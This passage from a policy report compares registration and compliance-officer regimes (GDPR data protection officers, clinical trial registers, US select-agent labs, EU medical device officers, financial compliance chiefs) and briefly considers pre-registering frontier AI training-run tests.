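- some DPOs held conflicting posts or lacked independence;
- some did not report to the highest level of management.

The favourable answers should be read with some caution, because an officer under pressure from management may hesitate to tell a regulator so in a questionnaire that the employer might see. The German authorities had objected to notification on similar grounds, arguing that firms do not report their own offences. The exercise also measured the DPO's working conditions more than the results of the work, so it cannot show how often an officer's advice changed a project.

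The European Commission reached a similar conclusion in its second report on the GDPR, in July 2024. It found that DPOs were generally competent and independent, but that some lacked resources or seniority, had other tasks, or were too little involved in their organisation's decisions. Both reports describe an office whose effectiveness depends heavily on the employer.

The privacy campaign group noyb surveyed more than 1,000 data protection professionals, many of them DPOs, for *GDPR: a culture of non-compliance?* (2024). About 74% thought an authority would find "relevant violations" if it inspected an average company that handles users' data. Noyb sues companies over data protection, so it may have attracted more pessimistic respondents. The survey also asked about the average company rather than the respondent's own. Still, most respondents were people whose job is to prevent such violations.

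### Paperwork or protection

Officers can be competent and busy while the people they are supposed to protect gain little. The best-known explanation comes from the American sociologist of law Lauren Edelman, who brought together her studies of employment discrimination in *Working Law* (2016). Civil rights law banned discrimination in the 1960s without specifying what employers had to do. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, and the offices' staff gradually reinterpreted the legal requirements in terms of good management. Judges then began to accept the procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman called this *symbolic compliance*, in which an organisation shows every visible sign of obeying the law whether or not its conduct has changed.

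*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) tested whether judges deferred in this way, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred over that period, treating the existence of a policy or procedure as relevant without asking whether it worked.

Ari Ezra Waldman, an American law professor, applied the theory to privacy. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy officers at technology companies. Senior privacy staff often described ambitious programmes, but many engineers said privacy specialists were little involved in their design work. Some engineers thought of privacy mainly as encryption or a notice to users. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman argued that impact assessments, training records and audits can become ends in themselves, especially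 if the staff responsible for them see their job as protecting the company from legal risk.

The retail chain could easily fall into this pattern. Its DPO could complete a template and record that a human makes the final decision, without ever asking whether recruiters read beyond the top five names. In one respect, the GDPR makes this easier than the law Edelman studied. American judges saw the employer's policy when deciding a case, while a data protection authority usually has no occasion to read the assessment.

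We cannot tell from Waldman's interviews how common the pattern is, and they came mainly from American companies, whose privacy officers lack the GDPR's protection against instructions and dismissal. By contrast, Bamberger and Mulligan, who interviewed leading firms in Germany and the United States, describe officers who influenced products during development.

The best quantitative evidence against the view that internal offices are merely symbolic comes from Edelman's own field. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002 and compared measures meant to bring more women and Black employees into management. Diversity training and evaluations of managers had the least effect. Making someone responsible, such as a diversity manager or a task force, produced the broadest gains, and training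 worked better in workplaces that had done so. A privacy officer does a different job, and nobody has an equally simple count of decisions that improved because of one.

The two bodies of work are compatible if having an officer matters less than what the officer can do. An officer who joins the project before the chain signs the contract can ask for test results and choose another supplier's tool if they are bad, while one who receives a finished form the day before launch can do little except sign it. Regulators also influence which kind of officer firms want, because a firm that expects someone to read its assessment critically has more use for an officer who knows the tool.

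### Proposals to narrow the duties

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, came close to abolishing the DPO. The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, introduced in 2022, would have replaced the post with a *senior responsible individual* from the organisation's management. It would also have limited record-keeping to high-risk processing and made consulting the authority voluntary. The senior responsible individual would have had more power than many DPOs, but senior managers often decide how their company uses data, and the Court of Justice identified this conflict of interest in *X-FAB Dresden*. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, kept the DPO and the record-keeping duty.

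In May 2025, the European Commission proposed that organisations with fewer than 750 employees should have to keep the Article 30 record only for processing likely to create a high risk. A small manufacturer would no longer have to list routine files, but each firm would judge for itself what was risky enough to list. If a firm wrongly classed a ranking tool as harmless, an inspector would find no sign of it in the record.

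In *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (2026), Aida Ponce Del Castillo warns that lifting a documentation duty can make violations harder to prove, particularly for workers, and leave authorities and courts to reconstruct facts that the controller once had to write down.

The Digital Omnibus, a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, leaves the rules on DPOs alone but changes those on impact assessments. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, would have the European Data Protection Board replace the national lists of processing that needs an assessment with one list for the whole EU. The Board would also publish a list of processing that needs no assessment, and a common template and method. A single list would help a chain with shops in several countries. A template would save work,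 but an easy form also suits firms that want to complete the paperwork without properly assessing the risks.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), it keeps the single list and would require firms to report data breaches only if they are likely to create a high risk, with a deadline of 96 hours. Firms currently have 72 hours and must report a breach unless it is unlikely to create any risk. Authorities would therefore receive fewer reports. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament would begin once Parliament had agreed its own position.

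In its January 2026 comments to the Council of the EU, Germany asked for small and medium-sized firms and low-risk processing to be exempted from the GDPR as far as higher EU law allows. It also proposed that organisations should still publish the DPO's contact details but no longer have to send them to the authority. This second change would save organisations very little, and authorities would lose their list of officers. The February draft did not include it.

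Germany can narrow its stricter national duty to appoint a DPO without waiting for the EU. The federal government and the states (Bund und Länder) agreed in the *Foederale Modernisierungsagenda* in December 2025 to cut back national rules that go beyond EU law, and named the Federal Data Protection Act as an example. According to BvD's *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025), the decision meant that the German duty would be repealed and only Article 37 of the GDPR would apply to companies.

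BvD, the German association of DPOs, argued that if the duty to appoint a DPO were repealed, companies would keep every other duty, lose the person who understood them and pay lawyers instead. Its members' income is at stake, and it gave no figures for the extra cost. It is correct that the other duties would remain, since repeal would not remove any of the required records or assessments.

The plan has changed since then. In July 2026 the leaders of the governing coalition agreed to reduce the number of DPOs in small and medium-sized companies, and Haufe reported that exceptions would remain for health data, biometric data and systematic profiling. By October David Diehl, a senior official in the interior ministry, was again talking about abolishing the duty to appoint one. He told a conference that DPOs do important work but that companies should decide how to organise data protection,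 according to Mittelstand Cafe's *BvD*. At the same event Michael Will, who heads Bavaria's authority for the private sector, suggested letting authorities order a company to appoint a DPO, for example after a violation. An order made after a violation would help with the company's later projects, but too late for applicants the first project had already harmed.

Frank Spaeing of the German Association for Data Protection recalls in *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* that German businesses lobbied for internal officers in the 1970s to avoid strict supervision. He concludes that a government that gives up the officers should strengthen the authorities in return. Spaeing works as an external DPO and has an interest in the outcome, but his point follows from the original arrangement, in which Germany exempted firms from notification because they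 had an internal officer.

After full repeal, using the ranking tool would no longer oblige the retail chain to have a DPO, because the German rule that links the officer to the impact assessment would be gone. A DPO the chain kept voluntarily would also lose the protection that decided the *Leistritz* case, since German law requires just cause only for dismissing a compulsory DPO. The government has announced a reform of the Federal Data Protection Act for 2027, according to *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*. On 2 December 2026, dpa-AFX's *Datenschutz für Unternehmen* (2026) reported that the cabinet had approved an outline for moving supervision of companies from the states to the federal commissioner, but that no bill existed yet.

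## Public registration of clinical trials

German officials complained that no organisation would report its own doubtful data processing on a notification form. Registers of clinical trials, which test treatments on human volunteers, largely avoid this problem. The *sponsor* (the company, university or agency responsible for a trial) files its plan before anyone knows the result, so it has no wrongdoing to report yet. Once the results exist, anyone can compare them with the plan. Researchers have done this for thousands of trials, so the evidence on trial registers is much better than the evidence on privacy registers.

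### How a dated entry works

Suppose a company tests a heart drug that does nothing. It can count deaths, strokes and heart attacks, and measure blood pressure and cholesterol on several dates. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome. With twenty independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks like a benefit is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. Real outcomes are correlated, which lowers the figure, but the company still has a fair chance of finding an apparent benefit to publish. It can then present that outcome as the one it had planned to test, a practice called *outcome switching*.

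To register a trial, the sponsor must name a *primary outcome*, the main measure by which it will judge the treatment, and state when it will be measured. If the 2021 entry names deaths within two years, and the 2025 article reports lower blood pressure after six months, a reader can see that the sponsor changed the outcome. Sponsors may amend their entries, sometimes for good reasons, but ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, keeps the earlier versions with their dates.

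A register also reveals trials whose results are never published. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) recalled that GlaxoSmithKline had settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. A doctor who reads only medical journals cannot know that such a trial took place, but with a public register the doctor can see that it ended, say, three years ago and ask what it found.

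### The journals' policy and the American law

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov and required sponsors to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. The site opened in 2000, but many sponsors ignored it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would not publish any trial that began recruiting after 1 July 2005 unless the sponsor had registered it before the first patient enrolled. Sponsors had until September 2005 to register older trials that were still running.

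The threat quickly increased registration. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of entries rose from 13,153 to 22,714 over that period. Researchers need publications for their careers, and companies need them to persuade doctors, so refusal by the leading journals was a more immediate danger than a law that nobody enforced.

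Congress extended the legal duty in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. It covers most trials of drugs and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but not the earliest safety trials. The sponsor must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, a little later than the journals allow. The sponsor must also post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, whether or not a journal publishes them. Sponsors can obtain a delay for products the FDA has not yet approved. Sponsors disagreed about which trials the law covered until detailed regulations took effect in January 2017.

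Neither rule has ensured that all trials register before they start. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that reached their main endpoint between 2014 and 2017 and found that only 64% had registered before they began. The rest had made no public commitment before the first patient enrolled, and that commitment is the most important part of an entry for detecting a switched outcome.

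### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that registration changes what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. All the trials received funding from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, and had direct costs above $500,000 a year. They chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so missing results were unlikely to distort the comparison.

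Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 2,000 samples.

Kaplan and Irvin found some evidence that registration explained the difference. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome, whereas every later paper did. Among the 25 later trials, 12 had significant positive results on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to choose a main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the later trials could have claimed success, which is not far below the earlier rate.

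But the comparison cannot show that registration caused the fall. Every later trial had registered before publication and no earlier one had, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more directly involved in designing and running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one other explanation, that later trials compared treatments with tougher alternatives, because the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). They stated that their design did not allow a causal conclusion.

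The trials' dates are a further reason for caution. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry preceded publication, even if the sponsor filed it when the trial was well under way. In their table, 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, and only one of those 18 showed a benefit. The researchers who ran those 18 may have fixed their outcomes on the register before they saw the results, but most must have designed their trials without it. Thirteen of the 25 also appeared before 2005, too early for the journals' policy to explain them.

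The 8% figure may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 review of very large trials in many fields of medicine, found that 33 of 120 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably made it harder to present a failed heart trial as a success, but nobody can tell from this sample how much of the drop registration explains.

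A more direct test is to compare each published article with its earlier plan. Ben Goldacre, a doctor and researcher at Oxford, and his colleagues did this in *COMPare* (2019) for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. They found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 trials and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of these letters. All five had endorsed rules on proper reporting, yet their editors had missed or tolerated most of the changes. Registration had not stopped researchers from switching outcomes, although it let outsiders find the switches by checking the plans.

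### Late results and unused fines

The duty to post results is easier to check, because a computer can compare the deadline with the date of posting. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) compares these dates for all 4,209 trials identifiable as due to report results under the 2017 regulations by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (40.9%), and either on time or late for 63.8%. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

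Companies did better than universities and hospitals, with about three times the odds of reporting on time after adjustment for other differences. US government sponsors did worst, reporting 31.4% of their trials on time. Experience made a bigger difference. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. This suggests that many late sponsors lacked staff who knew the rules, although a company may also report late to hide a bad result. DeVito and colleagues found that overdue results were more likely to stay missing when the sponsor was a company.

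The law allows the FDA to fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day and the government to withhold federal grants. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fine. The FDA had told them that it preferred voluntary compliance and concentrated on riskier trials and repeat offenders.

By April 2026, the FDA had issued 232 preliminary notices of noncompliance since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. A formal notice gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the violation before fines become possible. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page showed no fine against any of the eight recipients. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported two more notices, which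 the FDA sent to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October.

The few formal notices seem to have had an effect. The first went to Acceleron Pharma over an abandoned cancer drug. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* reports that Acceleron's findings had been behind a journal's paywall since 2019 and reached the public register only after the FDA threatened a fine. Ocugen, whose eye drug had failed its main test, submitted its results within the 30 days. Most sponsors with overdue results, however, have little reason to expect a notice. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to publish its preliminary notices and start imposing fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* explains that the agency agreed to publish the notices but refused to commit to fines.

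In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be legally required to report results had none on the register. The comparable share in 2019 was about 36%, so reporting has probably improved a little, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of trial. The newer figure does not measure how many results arrived late. On 30 March the agency had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily.

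Outsiders have done much of the checking. Because the FDA does not track compliance publicly, DeVito and colleagues at Oxford set up the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website that lists each overdue trial and its sponsor. UAEM used the site to press 39 sponsors with poor records. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. The gain is small, and without a comparison group UAEM cannot show that its campaign caused it. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* warns companies that patients who sue may cite results missing from the register as evidence of negligence, even if the FDA never imposes a penalty.

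Sponsors may be able to fix part of the problem internally. A University of Oxford news item on the 2020 study quoted a proposal for a senior "transparency officer" who would help researchers post their results on time. Such an officer could greatly help a hospital that runs two trials a year and has forgotten the deadline. The officer's work would be easy to judge, since anyone could check the register to see whether the hospital's results were overdue.

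### What a training run could borrow

Trial registers are most useful when entries are specific and filed before the results are known, and when outsiders compare them with those results. A frontier AI developer could file such an entry before a training run, stating the model's purpose, the planned tests for dangerous abilities, and the scores at which the developer will stop training or withhold the model. For example, the developer might promise to test at three points whether the model can break into a company's network unaided, and to pause if it succeeds in more than one attempt in ten. A promise only to "assess cyber risks" would be too vague to be useful.

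The registration date matters because a developer's incentives change during the training run. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to decide that a failed test was badly designed. If the company had registered a limit beforehand, it could still raise the limit, but it would have to do so openly and explain why.

AI developers, however, have no counterpart to the journals, because a company can sell a model without publishing a paper about it. The closest equivalent is McKernon and colleagues' proposal that business customers verify registration before using a model. This would be a weaker barrier, since an editor has plenty of other articles to print, while a customer may badly want that particular model. It would also require a law, whereas the journals could act on their own.

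Confidentiality is another obstacle. Anyone can read a trial's entry, but McKernon and colleagues wanted their register of models to be largely closed to the public. Officials would then have to make the comparisons, and the FDA's record gives little reason to rely on them to do so. A developer could instead publish the date of its plan and the general kinds of test, file the sensitive details under seal, and have an outside auditor compare those details with the results before release.

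AI tests also become outdated faster than medical outcomes. Death remains a valid outcome measure throughout a five-year trial, but a test of hacking ability may become too easy for new models within months, or miss an ability that nobody expected. Developers would need to replace tests during a run more often than sponsors change their outcomes. The register would have to keep every version with its date, so that an auditor could see whether the developer dropped a test before or after the model failed it.

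## Pathogen laboratories and medical device makers

American laboratories that keep anthrax or Ebola virus must register with the federal government and have an officer it has approved. Firms that sell medical devices in the European Union must also register and name an officer, but the checks are much lighter. In both sectors, the regulator can find a contact in the register, and the officer helps keep the organization's records accurate.

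### Registering a laboratory

The Federal Select Agent Program has overseen these laboratories since 2003. Congress required it in 2002, the year after letters containing anthrax killed five people. *Select agents* are the pathogens and toxins on the programme's list, including ricin and the causes of smallpox, plague and foot-and-mouth disease. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. The law requires a review of the list every two years. The latest revision removed five pathogens (Federal Register, 2024). Three were species of *Brucella*, the agents that laboratories had most often registered with the CDC.

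*Registration and related security risk assessments*, in the US government's online text of its regulations (eCFR), requires a private university to have a certificate of registration before it may hold any plague bacteria. The university's application lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. The FBI checks the records of those people, the university and the managers in charge of the work. Inspectors then visit to compare the building with the application.

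By the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. That year's checks barred 18 people, most often because they were in the country unlawfully or had a serious criminal conviction.

This registration works as a licence, since officials can refuse a complete application to protect public health. It can also be slow. Of the fifteen applications under review in 2024, two dated from 2019, and the programme approved one of them that year. The annual report does not explain the delays, though some applicants may not have finished their buildings.

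The certificate covers one site, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. Inspectors normally review the whole facility before the certificate is renewed. Between renewals, the university must get approval before it adds a room or another agent, or changes its research aims. In 2024 the programme approved 960 amendments for its 230 registered organisations, and more than half of these changed descriptions of the research.

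### The Responsible Official

Every registered laboratory must have a *Responsible Official*. The university chooses this person, but the government must approve the choice after an FBI check. The rules in the eCFR require the official to have authority to act for the university and to be physically present at the site. The official must also:

- ensure that someone inspects every registered room each year, and that the laboratory corrects any faults;
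- apply for approval before anything in the registration changes;
- tell the programme immediately when the laboratory ends someone's access, and why;
- report select agents that turn up in diagnostic samples;
- give staff the contact details of government hotlines that take anonymous reports.

The university may also appoint alternates, who need the same authority when they stand in. If the official leaves, the university must tell the programme at once, and may keep working with its agents only if it appoints another approved person. An alternate who has already passed the FBI check can make finding a replacement much easier. The programme approved 46 changes of Responsible Official in 2024, or one for every five registered organisations.

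If a technician finds nine vials of plague in a freezer where the inventory lists ten, the technician must immediately tell the Responsible Official, and the laboratory must report the loss to the programme. Because of the register, the programme already knows which laboratory holds the strain, for what work, and who has access to it. Having a designated official means that reporting the loss doesn't depend on which member of staff feels responsible for it.

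Laboratories reported nine losses in 2024. One laboratory later recovered its material, and the other eight cases resulted from poor record-keeping, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory.

A Responsible Official has more power than a data protection officer, who can only advise and need not report a breach. The regulation does not protect the official from dismissal, but the laboratory has to report the official's departure.

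### The forgotten smallpox vials

On 1 July 2014, when the programme was eleven years old, an FDA scientist found smallpox in a cardboard box in a shared cold room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland. He was clearing the room as the FDA prepared to move its laboratories out of the building, and he found twelve boxes that weren't his. They contained 327 glass vials, apparently from between 1946 and 1964 (FDA, 2016). Six were labelled as smallpox, and the CDC later found live virus in two of those.

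The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and wanted only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, to keep the virus. The rules for a registered smallpox laboratory now require at least four security barriers, guards armed or otherwise equipped to stop an intruder, and a Top Secret clearance for anyone who handles the virus unescorted. The forgotten smallpox vials had none of this protection. They sat in a corner that staff rarely used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox find was among hundreds of other long-lost vials, FDA says* (2014).

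A register of declared holdings could not have revealed the forgotten material, because nobody knew to declare it. *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel* (Bernard), which presents the findings of an expert group appointed by NIH, states that NIH failed to account for all its select agents when it first registered in 2003. The FDA did not make a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, when smallpox was declared eradicated, or in 2003.

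NIH also had a Responsible Official, but the official's duty to arrange annual inspections covers registered rooms, and the cold room was not registered. The register and the official's inspections were both based on what the laboratory had declared, so neither revealed the vials. NIH owned the building and the FDA used it, but no single person was responsible for everything in the cold room. The scientist who found the vials had started using the room in 1992 and recalled that it was not empty then.

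The official was far more useful once someone called. The scientist found the first smallpox label at about 12:30, but his superiors did not contact the official until about 5:30, some five hours later. One of them then carried the vials across the campus in a taped cardboard box, which broke the programme's packaging guidelines. By six o'clock the official had secured them in a registered laboratory, and by 6:35 had spoken to the FBI and the CDC.

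To fix the problem, the FDA inspected every storage area, including those where it expected to find nothing, instead of starting from the register. It also made one named person responsible for each area. Scientists who leave must now destroy their dangerous samples or transfer them to a new owner.

Such finds are fairly common. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) counts at least 100 reports since 2003 from organisations that discovered select agents they had not registered. Often a scientist had left without handing over the samples, or the label used an obsolete name. The true number is probably higher, because unregistered possession can bring civil or criminal penalties, which gives a person who finds an old vial a reason to destroy it and say nothing.

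APHIS proposed an explicit duty to report discoveries immediately and a form for reporting them, but its final rule that December changed only the list of agents. The CDC asked for comment on a discovery form in September 2026, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary on a training company's website.

### What inspections find

In its figures on declared holdings, the programme reported that it carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and suspended or revoked no registrations. It concluded that most registered organisations complied with the rules. The lack of suspensions could reflect good compliance or lenient inspectors, and the programme was assessing its own work.

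The same annual report contains 273 reports of *releases*, in which an agent escaped its container or may have exposed a worker. Registered organisations sent in 83 of them, and unregistered organisations, such as hospital laboratories that unexpectedly found a select agent in a patient's sample, sent in the other 190. The unregistered organisations also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. Nobody fell ill. A diagnostic laboratory may handle such a sample without registering if it reports the agent and, usually within seven days, destroys the sample or transfers it to a registered laboratory. The programme therefore learned of most of these incidents through a duty to notify that also applied to laboratories with no reason to register.

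*High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was more critical. It found that the programme was not fully independent of the laboratories it inspected, because its parent agencies owned some of them, and that it had not formally assessed which activities posed the greatest risk. Experts and laboratory staff told the auditors that inspectors spent a lot of time counting vials. A thief could take a drop from a vial and grow more without changing the count. Theft of an AI model would be equally hard to detect from an inventory, because copying the model leaves the original in place.

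### EUDAMED

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices by risk. The maker of an ordinary wheelchair declares for itself that the product meets the rules, but the maker of a pacemaker needs a certificate from a *notified body*, a testing organisation that a member state has authorised for this work.

Medical device manufacturers must register themselves and their devices in EUDAMED, the European Commission's database of medical devices. Under Article 31, the manufacturer first registers its address and the name and contact details of its compliance officer. A national authority checks the entry and issues a registration number. Under Article 29, the manufacturer then registers each model before selling it, with an identification code that also appears on the label or packaging. No official judges the device's safety during registration, although a notified body will already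 have assessed the riskier devices. The AI Act's database of high-risk systems works in much the same way.

A manufacturer must update its registered details within a week of any change and confirm them after one year, then every second year. These details are public, so a hospital or a patient's lawyer can find the manufacturer as easily as an inspector can.

The legislators planned for EUDAMED to be ready in spring 2020, but most duties to use it would begin only after an independent audit of the whole database. It has six parts: firms, devices, certificates, market surveillance, clinical studies and incident reports. One unfinished part could delay mandatory use of the other five. In 2019 the Commission postponed the launch to May 2022. It missed that date too, largely because the part for clinical studies was badly behind. The Commission began opening finished parts for voluntary use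 in December 2020, but member states kept their own registers, so a manufacturer that used EUDAMED early might have to file the same information twice.

A 2024 amendment allowed each part of EUDAMED to become compulsory when it was ready. The parts for firms, devices, certificates and market surveillance became compulsory on 28 May 2026, six years later than planned. Models already on sale before that date must be registered by 28 November 2026. The parts for clinical studies and incidents were not in this first group, so officials have to look outside EUDAMED for reports of device failures.

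The duty to have a compliance officer required no software and took effect with the rest of the Regulation in May 2021. For the next five years, European device makers had to have an officer, but using the European register was optional.

### The person responsible for regulatory compliance

Article 15 calls this officer the *person responsible for regulatory compliance*. The officer needs either a degree in a relevant subject, such as law, medicine or engineering, and one year's experience in device regulation or quality management, or four years' experience without the degree. The law makes the officer responsible for ensuring that:

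- the firm checks devices properly before it releases them;
- the technical documents and the declaration of conformity are complete and current;
- the firm monitors its devices after sale;
- the firm reports serious incidents to the authorities;
- devices for clinical studies come with the required safety statement.

The list does not include keeping the EUDAMED entry accurate, which remains the manufacturer's duty. The officer may well do it in practice, but is less closely tied to the register than a pathogen laboratory's Responsible Official, who must personally apply for every change.

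| | Responsible Official | Person responsible for regulatory compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Laboratory chooses, government approves | Manufacturer chooses, law sets qualifications |
| Protection | None against dismissal, but the laboratory must report a departure | No disadvantage for doing the job properly |
| Access | On site, with yearly inspections of registered rooms | Responsible for technical documents and checks before release |
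| Power to stop work | Authority to act for the laboratory | No explicit veto |
| Reports outside | Must report certain events personally | Must ensure that the firm reports incidents |

The protection from disadvantage covers both employees and contractors, but it helps contractors less because a firm that dislikes their advice can let the contract expire without giving a reason.

A more serious limit of Article 15 is that an officer who takes part in a fraud is unlikely to use its support to stop a bad product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years and hid this from its notified body. In 2013 a court in Marseille convicted the founder and four managers, including the quality director, of fraud. The scandal helped bring about the 2017 Regulation.

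### Cost and scale

The American regime is expensive for each registrant. Besides the initial checks, a laboratory with the most dangerous agents needs alarms, at least three security barriers and continuing assessments of its staff. The programme carries out almost one inspection a year per registered organisation. MedTech Europe, an industry association, counts roughly 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe. Inspecting them at the same rate would take more than 30,000 visits a year.

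The cost is easier to justify when it falls on 230 organisations and a single escape could start an epidemic. The cost may also discourage laboratories from keeping agents they rarely use. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations gave up their registrations, and the three that did so in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Each withdrawal leaves one fewer place to guard, though strict rules may also have ended some useful research.

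The EU matches the level of outside review to a medical device's risk, but it requires even makers of low-risk devices such as wheelchairs to have a compliance officer. A firm with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets may use an outside contractor, provided that person is permanently and continuously available. One contractor can serve several firms, so an inspector who calls the number listed in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, may reach someone who seldom visits the factory. In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing the detailed qualification requirements for officers and relaxing the availability rule for small firms. The changes would save those firms money, but they would also make the officer listed in the database less likely to know the product.

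## Compliance officers in registered financial firms

Financial regulators can fine compliance officers personally and ban them from the industry, whereas data protection officers bear no such liability. Some compliance officers must also ensure that their firm reports its own customers to the state. Three designs show how these duties change an officer's incentives.

| | Compliance chief of a US investment adviser | US anti-money-laundering officer | UK senior manager |
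|---|---|---|---|
| Does a regulator approve the person? | No | No | Yes, before they start |
| What must reach the authorities? | The firm's registration form | Reports on suspicious transactions | Anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know |
| When can a regulator penalise the person? | Usually for joining in wrongdoing, misleading the regulator or wholly neglecting the job | For failing to run an effective programme | For not taking reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area |

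### Registering an investment adviser

An investment adviser manages other people's money or tells them how to invest it. In the United States, an adviser with more than about $100 million under management generally has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The adviser files *Form ADV*, which covers its clients, assets, owners, conflicts of interest and disciplinary record, and updates it at least once a year. Much of the form is public. The SEC can refuse an applicant on limited grounds, but registration doesn't mean the SEC has checked the adviser's results.

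The adviser must also adopt written compliance procedures, review them every year and designate a chief compliance officer to administer them, as SEC Actions' *SEC's OCIE Issues Alert on Key Compliance Issues* explains. The adviser's owner can appoint a relative to the post and can also remove the officer. The SEC's rule for mutual funds is stricter, because the board, including most of its independent directors, must approve the officer's appointment, pay and removal. An adviser's officer does not have this protection and has no general duty to report violations to the SEC.

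### Madoff's entry on the register

Bernard Madoff's New York firm had been a registered broker since 1960. It also ran an advisory business that was a *Ponzi scheme*, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The business claimed to buy shares and options for its clients and reported remarkably steady gains. Madoff had avoided registering as an adviser by describing the clients as brokerage customers and claiming he had little discretion over their trades.

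An SEC investigation ended that arrangement, and the firm filed its Form ADV on 25 August 2006. The SEC's inspector general later found that the enforcement staff had considered this a "good result" because registration would bring extra scrutiny and on-site inspections.

The form falsely listed 23 accounts with $11.7 billion, a figure that rose to $17.1 billion by 2008, while the firm had about 4,000 accounts, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2012) against Madoff's brother Peter. Those accounts purportedly held more than $65 billion, according to Justice Department figures reported in Family Wealth Report's *Peter Madoff Pleads Guilty, Faces 10 Years In Jail*.

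The inspector general found that the SEC never carried out the promised inspections of the advisory business between its registration and Madoff's confession in December 2008. The agency had rated the firm a medium risk based on the firm's own answers on Form ADV, so an adviser could lower its chance of an inspection by lying on the form. But the false figures only partly excuse the SEC, since an adviser that reported managing $17.1 billion was already large enough to warrant an inspection.

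The SEC also had far better information than the form provided. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, counted six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. One complainant wrote in 2000, 2001 and 2005. His last submission, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. In 2003, a hedge fund manager questioned whether Madoff was trading options in the volume he claimed. In 2004, SEC examiners found emails in which another firm's staff worked out step by step that he could not be.

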